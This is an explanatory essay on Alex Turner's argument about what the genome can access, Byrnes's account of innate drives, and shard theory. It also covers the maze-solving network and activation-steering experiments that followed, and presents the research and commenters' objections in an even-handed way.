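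Turner cited people born blind as evidence against another suggestion, that concepts form in predictable places in the brain, where an innate circuit could find them. Edge detectors might always develop in the primary visual cortex, shape detectors in another regular spot, and the concept of a person at a reliable position relative to both. The circuit could then check that position and reward thoughts about people. But people born blind develop dramatically different functional areas, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else, and the circuit would miss it. If the circuit were an important reason why people care about each other, people born blind would lack that source of concern. Since they do care about other people, Turner concluded that there is probably no such circuit.

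He called this counterargument decisive in the comments, which is too strong. One commenter replied that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout corresponds to the algorithm it runs, so the concept of a person might not have moved in the sense that matters. The case is also evidence only against a circuit that relies on a fixed location, since a system that learned to recognise people partly from voices and touch could work just as well in a blind child.

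### Could the genome find a concept anyway?

Another commenter proposed that the genome could specify a concept through examples. It might store a few compressed images of trees, and once the brain had formed, some process could find the neuron that responded to them most strongly. The commenter did not think this actually happens with trees, but used the example to illustrate that genes need only indicate a concept, without defining its boundaries. Genes might identify death, for instance, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act.

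Turner accepted that some possible genomes could do this. He compared such schemes to alignment proposals that nobody can refute on the spot but that fail when tried. The death example also relies on ingredients, such as illness and loss of power, that are themselves learned concepts. And people need an innate fear of death less than it may seem. As another participant argued, death is obviously bad for almost anything a person already values, and children often have to be told that it isn't just a long sleep. Byrnes doesn't think humans are genetically hardwired to fear death either.

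The proposal is more plausible for values closely tied to sensory input. Genes could build a face detector that stores the face a baby sees most and attaches reward to it. That face would usually be a parent's, or an adoptive parent's if the child was adopted. This mechanism might explain much of why children become attached to particular relatives, though it would not locate the concept of family.

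A different objection came from a commenter who pointed out that evolution had built elaborate control systems long before the cortex existed. Even organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger. In the commenter's view, the cortex learns partly by predicting bodily signals from these older systems, so its concepts become tied to those signals as the concepts form. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off a fear response in the body, and the brain plans to avoid such situations. The commenter thought Turner's post had confused many people.

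Turner agreed that the post should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts, which was the point in dispute. The weapon example shows that a learned concept can trigger an innate reaction, but this would also happen if the person had learned the association, so it is not evidence of such access. Still, explaining how people come to have values requires an account of how that association forms, and Turner's post did not offer one.

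Turner's confidence changed only a little. He first put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people at under 4 per cent. After talking with Ngo, he put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent, which he described as an increase from 4. On 29 August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s dispute about animal instinct. Konrad Lorenz had treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research by Kuo that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate does not explain how it develops. His argument is a good reason to distrust easy appeals to instinct, but it is only weak evidence about what the genome can access in a human brain.

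### How an innate reaction could attach to a learned concept

Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how the connection might form. In *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, learns from scratch. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including those for innate drives.

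His *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) explains the difficulty with an example. An acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks the listener is stupid. Some pattern of firing in the listener's cortex represents this, and that pattern has to engage an innate drive to be liked. Genes cannot wire those particular neurons to the drive. Saying that the brain learns the connection is not a sufficient explanation, because a learning algorithm needs some signal that indicates when it is right.

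Byrnes's answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) starts with crude innate detectors. One circuit in the brainstem, for example, responds to skittering movement and makes the person jittery. A separate predictor learns to predict this reaction from activity in the cortex, with the reaction itself as the training signal. Once the person has had some experience of spiders, the predictor fires when they hear that one is behind them, and its output can trigger the reaction with no spider in sight. The genome determines where the predictor sends its output and what trains it, while experience determines which concepts activate it.

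Attention helps attach the reaction to the right concept. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the brainstem first forces their attention onto the spider. Otherwise the predictor might learn to produce fear at the thought of Taylor Swift.

To explain social feelings, Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people train a general signal that means "thinking of another person". When it fires, the brain briefly stops attending to the state of its own body, so the Steering Subsystem can treat any feeling the cortex then represents as the other person's. Innate circuits could respond to that feeling with compassion or spite. In the online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he considers the background and the basic predictor mechanism rock-solid, but calls his account of the specific social instincts speculative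 and oversimplified at best.

Goslings show how such a system can go wrong. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they attach to a salient object, which in nature is almost always their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a rough visual detector trains a "mommy" predictor during those hours, and that the training then stops permanently. The goose's genes don't identify its mother, but the process works as long as she is the one moving nearby.

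None of this contradicts Turner's claim as he defined it. But it makes it less plausible that genes can shape values only loosely, since a crude detector with a good teaching arrangement can produce a fairly precise result. This picture also better fits two findings about animals that are not readily predicted if animals value only what past reward has reinforced. Salt-starved rats are drawn to cues that predict extremely salty water, and hormonal changes in pregnancy prepare first-time mothers to groom and look after their young immediately.

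Some neuroscientists have adopted Byrnes's division. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use it to explain why recent atlases of the mouse brain found, surprisingly, the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons, but they are largely the same types repeated with modest local variation. They argue that a general learning system can grow by copying units, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own machinery. On this view, what a piece of cortex represents depends mostly on its inputs and training, as Turner assumed.

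Chen and Macosko's review fits less well with his picture of simple innate machinery. It describes the steering system as a complex reward function and counts compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives. It also cites cases in which electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. The atlases are independent evidence, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation is less independent, since they credit Byrnes with inspiring it. Variety in cell types also cannot show that the predictors exist. Adam Marblestone favours the theory but writes in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, that its details are far from validated and that testing them would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

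### The objection from heritability

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory, which relies on Turner's argument about the genome, was a relatively blank-slate account of human values. Miller pointed out that values are heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for part of the variation between people. The heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise from childhood to adulthood, but he thought shard theory implied that it should fall as people gained experience. He also noted that genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex.

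Turner had answered a similar objection with the example of mathematical ability. It is presumably heritable too, but ancestral humans faced little selection for it, and he doubted that genes hardcode it. Genes might instead improve the learning settings in brain regions that usually end up handling mathematics, or change how neurons there first connect. He expected similar explanations for heritable biases.

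This reply works because heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, and doesn't measure how genes act. Byrnes, who accepts the evidence from twin studies, also explained why heritability rises with age. If people inherit different reward functions, they will gradually find the ideas and ways of living that suit them. A sheltered child with a disposition towards authoritarianism may not meet any authoritarian arguments until adulthood.

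Miller also argued that the genome never needs to "scan" a finished adaptation. It builds a spine without having to locate one in an adult body, and if a variant works better, natural selection spreads it. Turner accepted that evolution had shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely, and denied only that it had done so with a circuit that fires exactly when they think about death. The comparison with a spine is not close enough to refute him, since a spine develops in the same place in everyone, while a concept of death depends on what a person has learned. But Miller was right that natural selection can favour the results of a developmental process without a separate gene for each result, and that not understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour is no reason to ignore what it evolved to do.

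### What the three possibilities would mean for AI

In an appendix, Turner wrote that at least one of three things must be true:

1. The inaccessibility of learned concepts is a solvable problem for AI alignment, and the genome solved it.
2. The genome solved it in a way that AI designers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

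If the genome has a solution that people can copy, designers could hope to point an AI's motivation at a concept such as "tree" before training. The solution would be of little help to them if it depends on something only evolution had, such as an enormous number of tries, since people may get very few with advanced AI. The commenter who proposed stored examples favored this second possibility, expecting the human method to fail for a superintelligence with very alien concepts.

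Turner chose the third and thought it would be enormous news for alignment. People reliably come to care about their families, food and dogs. If they do so without any gene locating those concepts, a training process can produce values about real things even when its designers can't read the learner's mind. Later that July, he argued that alignment researchers should study people, using the inference that innate rewards are crude as a premise.

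How encouraging this is depends on how much innate machinery the process needs. Byrnes guesses that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. Designers could write thousands of lines, but they would first have to learn what to put in them. The brain's version also works only under roughly normal conditions. In abnormal ones, a goose can end up following a boot.

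## The argument that humans are the best available evidence about alignment

Later in July 2022, Turner argued in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* that alignment researchers should begin with the one kind of general intelligence that already has values. When part of the problem worried him, he now asked how people cope with it. He credited Pope with the habit, and said he was writing as "someone who previously needed to read it".

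### The diamond problem

Turner's main example was a puzzle from Arbital, a website that explained alignment concepts. The task is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Diamond has a crisp definition, carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the puzzle sets aside the difficulty of describing complicated human values. The remaining difficulty is making an AI care about something in the world rather than about its sensor readings.

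The ideas on Arbital began with variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every program that might be generating its observations. A designer might write a utility function that searches those programs for representations of carbon atoms, but the function would stop working once the agent adopted a theory of physics that did not include atoms. Researchers call this problem ontology identification, which means finding the thing one cares about in a world model whose basic categories can change.

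Turner thought these were reasonable guesses from that starting point, but saw little evidence for starting there. He compared it to telling a friend about a lost phone and hearing the friend suggest latitude −34.44006, longitude −64.61333, because it seemed promising and at least wasn't in the ocean. The phone could be there, but the friend has no evidence for that spot in particular.

Some people do care about diamonds, and each of them came to care through some chain of causes, even if no one knows what it was. Nothing guarantees, however, that the problem of writing a diamond-maximising program has a neat solution. Turner also expected the first general AI to form its values much more as a person does within a lifetime than as AIXI would. So far, today's leading systems fit that expectation loosely, since they are neural networks that learn from data, but they learn by predicting trillions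 of words of text, which no child does.

One commenter knew of nobody who valued diamonds for their chemistry, and blamed deceptive marketing for their appeal. Turner replied that he had introspected and found himself weakly attracted to the idea of acquiring some. His argument would have worked equally well with love for a dog. Still, someone who wants a diamond ring may mostly want a rare gift, and does not want to turn the galaxy into diamonds. People show that a mind can care about things outside itself, and Turner expected trained agents to do so by default. He agreed that getting an agent to care about the specific things its designers choose is a further problem.

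Other readers defended the formal puzzle. One said that researchers sometimes need a formalisation to play with, whatever it is. Another compared AIXI to the infinitely large machines of complexity theory, which resemble no real computer but still teach people about real ones because the details they leave out don't affect the question. Turner asked how anyone knew that this was true of AIXI. Complexity theory has decades of results that carried over to real programs, and work on AIXI has no comparable record. The reader who made the comparison also suspected that humans keep their values attached to the world only because they are an easy case. If so, Turner's evidence, like the formal puzzle, may not carry over to other cases. Turner later added a note saying that there might be good reasons to study ontology identification, and that he objected to the unsupported jump to it.

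Turner had made such a jump himself. In 2018 he had an idea for making an AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The AI would simulate many ways in which its designers might have misspecified it, and avoid plans that would turn out horribly under most of them. People are the only intelligent minds known to have wanted to be corrigible and helpful to each other, but he did not ask how they come to want that. As late as 2021 he thought humans were hopelessly messy, and he wanted a clean design instead.

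### The alien's protein computers

Turner imagined a visiting alien who mentions that its civilisation has solved alignment. The aliens built protein computers and trained them with something like deep reinforcement learning. The hardcoded rewards may have been fairly crude, such as a circuit that fires when the senses detect a certain carbohydrate. Some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works beyond human intelligence, but it leaves a few billion of the computers behind to inspect. Turner thought that many alignment researchers should then make it their top priority to find out how the aliens did it.

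Unlike evolution, the aliens in the story intended to produce human values. Turner noted this difference but considered it irrelevant, since the protein computers exist either way. It matters, though, if the goal is to produce values chosen in advance. Whatever values people ended up with would have been human values, so the fact that people have human values is no evidence that the process can achieve that goal.

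One supporter concluded from Turner's argument about the genome that researchers should spend less effort on specifying rewards exactly and more on learning how crude rewards lead to values. That conclusion fails if evolution did wire rewards to learned concepts. The case for studying people would still hold, because their values would have an explanation, even if designers couldn't copy it. If Byrnes is right about social instincts, the most useful thing to learn from people may be the details of the innate machinery that Turner expected to be simple.

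Turner wanted to understand how people acquire their values well enough to build an AI that made diamonds, then adjust the process so that the AI pressed green buttons forever instead. He explicitly set aside the argument that alignment "works well" for dogs and people and so might work for something slightly smarter. To explain his own liking for diamonds, he would need to know which reward circuits had to fire and how often, and which concepts he had to learn first. Nobody had such an account. An example in the comments of what a mechanistic explanation of human niceness would look like used letters as placeholders for the reward circuits and childhood experiences.

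Turner also distinguished learning within a lifetime from evolution. As he understood him, Yudkowsky thought that evolution had selected for genetic fitness but produced an unpredictable mix of other desires, and that this was a bad sign for anyone training an AI towards a goal. Turner gave this argument little weight because nobody is going to rerun evolution to build an AI. He compared a training run to one person's life, and the genes to the architecture and reward settings that engineers choose. Shard theory kept this emphasis. When Pope appeared on AXRP in June 2023, Filan introduced the theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

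One reader thought it hopelessly naive to rely on empathy, since AI will not face the pressures that made empathy useful to our ancestors. A defender answered that the Wright brothers didn't need to re-evolve birds to fly. That is a good answer to the claim that only evolution can produce empathy, but engineers who don't repeat evolution's many trials need another way to find reward settings that work.

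### Would the mechanisms carry over?

Another commenter argued that people treat each other well partly because they are roughly equal in power. People are not very aligned with animals, and a person who had held all the power in the world since birth, and had learned to end every conflict by destroying the opposition, would probably not be very aligned with anyone. The commenter suggested that equality matters because a healthy person may fall ill, and so has a prudent reason to support rules that protect the weak. Those rules may then extend to people who were never strong. An AI that never expected to be weak would not have this reason to support them.

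Defenders of the post pointed out that loving parents, pet owners and vegans care about creatures at their mercy, so equal power can't be the whole explanation for why people care about others. But none of these people has absolute power, and one defender conceded that the person in the commenter's example would probably turn out as the commenter described.

Some recent work looks to society more than to individual learning to explain why people behave well. *Alignment is social*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, treats getting self-interested humans to act in ways that benefit others as the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies. It criticises AI researchers for concentrating on individual preferences. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that social norms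 and institutions do not constrain AI systems as they do people. If norms and institutions are a large part of what keeps people decent, a complete theory of how one brain acquires its values would still leave much of that decency unexplained.

The commenter who raised the point about power also said that many researchers had already considered the human mechanisms and concluded that they wouldn't scale. A defender replied that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamic principles behind bird flight made far more capable machines possible. Until somebody knows exactly why some people come to care about animals, nobody can say whether a similar process would make an AI care about people. The reply counters confident pessimism but gives no grounds for optimism, since people needed a theory of flight to know that airliners should have wings like birds but didn't need to flap them.

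The same defender found the variation among people encouraging. Picking the most aligned person out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of selection, because halving the group ten times leaves about one person. If so little selection is enough to find someone far kinder than the median person, there should be plenty of room to strengthen whatever makes people kind.

The arithmetic is right, but bits measure how rare such a person is, not how kind. If kindness follows a bell curve, the one-in-a-thousand person is about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and the one-in-a-million person, at 20 bits, is about 4.8. Doubling the selection therefore increases the distance above average by only about half. Variation among humans also doesn't show how far a trait can go beyond the human range. People vary a good deal in height, for example, but nobody is four metres tall. And the selection requires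 a way to tell who is really kind, which is much of the difficulty with AI.

A commenter also objected that human values look stable only because humans are limited. If people could modify themselves freely and become far more intelligent, the commenter expected that different parts of them would stay fixed and little of what they now value would survive. Turner asked whether someone who had a range of value-changing pills and understood what each would do would really choose one that left them almost completely unaligned with their old values. The commenter replied that sex and children once came together, and that when contraception separated them, people kept the enjoyment of sex and decided in retrospect that their true values had survived.

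The pill example depends on foresight that people lacked when they adopted contraception, so it doesn't answer the worry about gradual drift. Turner's better reply was that he wanted to learn the principles by which people keep their values when their picture of the world changes, and use them to build AI, rather than scale up a human being. The commenter agreed that people have some skill at this, but doubted that the human version would work for a superintelligence.

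### Shard theory

One reader compared the post's title to announcing that nuclear forces provide an untapped wealth of energy, which is true but not much help without a way to tap it. *The shard theory of human values*, which Turner and Pope published in September 2022, proposed a way to use the evidence from humans. It draws on predictive learning, by which the brain acquires concepts, and on reinforcement learning.

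*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates the theory with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry activates. Credit assignment, the process that determines which thoughts get reinforced, then strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. In this theory, a person's values are a collection of shards.

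To predict how someone will behave on seeing their mother again, a shard theorist asks which shards the meeting will activate, how the last visit went, and whether the person is shy or tired, rather than calculating the best action for some fixed life goal. The theory also predicts that people care more about those they can see, because most of the relevant reinforcement happened when other people were present. That seems true, but it is not a very risky prediction. When a reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons ever move between shards, the reply was that the answers would probably have to wait for a mathematical description.

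Turner also went back to the diamond problem that autumn, with a concrete plan for training an AI to value diamonds. A critic replied that the plan would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, not a general intelligence. This is a fair worry about the whole approach, because people acquire their attachments while learning about everything else.

### The mouse in the maze

Turner had acknowledged that human value formation might be too complicated to study, in which case researchers could study simpler agents. In early 2023 his team studied one such agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It was a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained with PPO to guide a mouse to cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner of the maze. When it was somewhere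 else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

The team took about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverge, and tried to predict from a few distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, against 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent that cared only about getting its reward soon would count steps, so this suggests that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. Turner had proposed this test before the project began, and shard theory had led him to expect this result. The team also expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the corner, but an early analysis that controlled for the other distances found the opposite.

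Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, which has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Eleven of these channels appeared to track the cheese. To check, they replaced the activations in those eleven channels with ones recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the matching spot in the maze. The mouse was hard to steer to some spots, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other circuits also track the cheese.

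A reader asked why the team described one of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. The editing experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because a mouse with one fixed goal and a false belief would also walk to the wrong place. The team found that subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly. The mouse's behaviour, especially the effect of straight-line distance, is better evidence that it has several goals.

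That behaviour is also a problem for Krakovna and Kramar's count, which assumes that a trained agent learns one goal under which its training behaviour was optimal. Going to the corner isn't such a goal, because a mouse that reaches the corner may not have found the cheese. But the evidence comes from one small network trained by one method. A commenter expected newer algorithms that plan with a learned world model, such as DreamerV3, to behave more like pure reward maximisers, and suggested testing them on the same task.

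Specialised channels may not be typical either. A follow-up, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found none in the agent it examined. Strongly negative activations marked the regions of interest and became much more positive as the agent collected what was there. Adding a constant across a channel could still redirect the agent completely.

### Turner's verdict in 2024

In October 2024 Turner wrote that shard theory was broadly correct, but that he and Pope never got far into its interesting parts because they had underestimated the work needed to explain the basic intuitions. He wished he had set out his claims as neat propositions, which are easier to criticise, and had called the theory the "shard frame". The name matters because people expect a theory to rule things out, and almost any behaviour that varies with the situation can be described in terms of shards. He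 still thought a formal theory was possible. He found shards harder to identify in chatbots than in people or the maze network, but considered the frame productive for language models too.

Turner switched to experiments at the end of 2022 because AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was also tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that such arguments achieve little, and that he should instead do something other people didn't know how to do and mention shard theory when they asked how.

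The cheese vector was the first result of this advice. Turner's team then steered the language model GPT-2-XL by adding differences between its activations on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The technique inspired dozens of follow-up papers, but an attempt to use it to raise Gemini's benchmark scores failed. The technique's success is only weak evidence for shard theory, because Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors from language models in May 2022, months before Turner and Pope published the theory.
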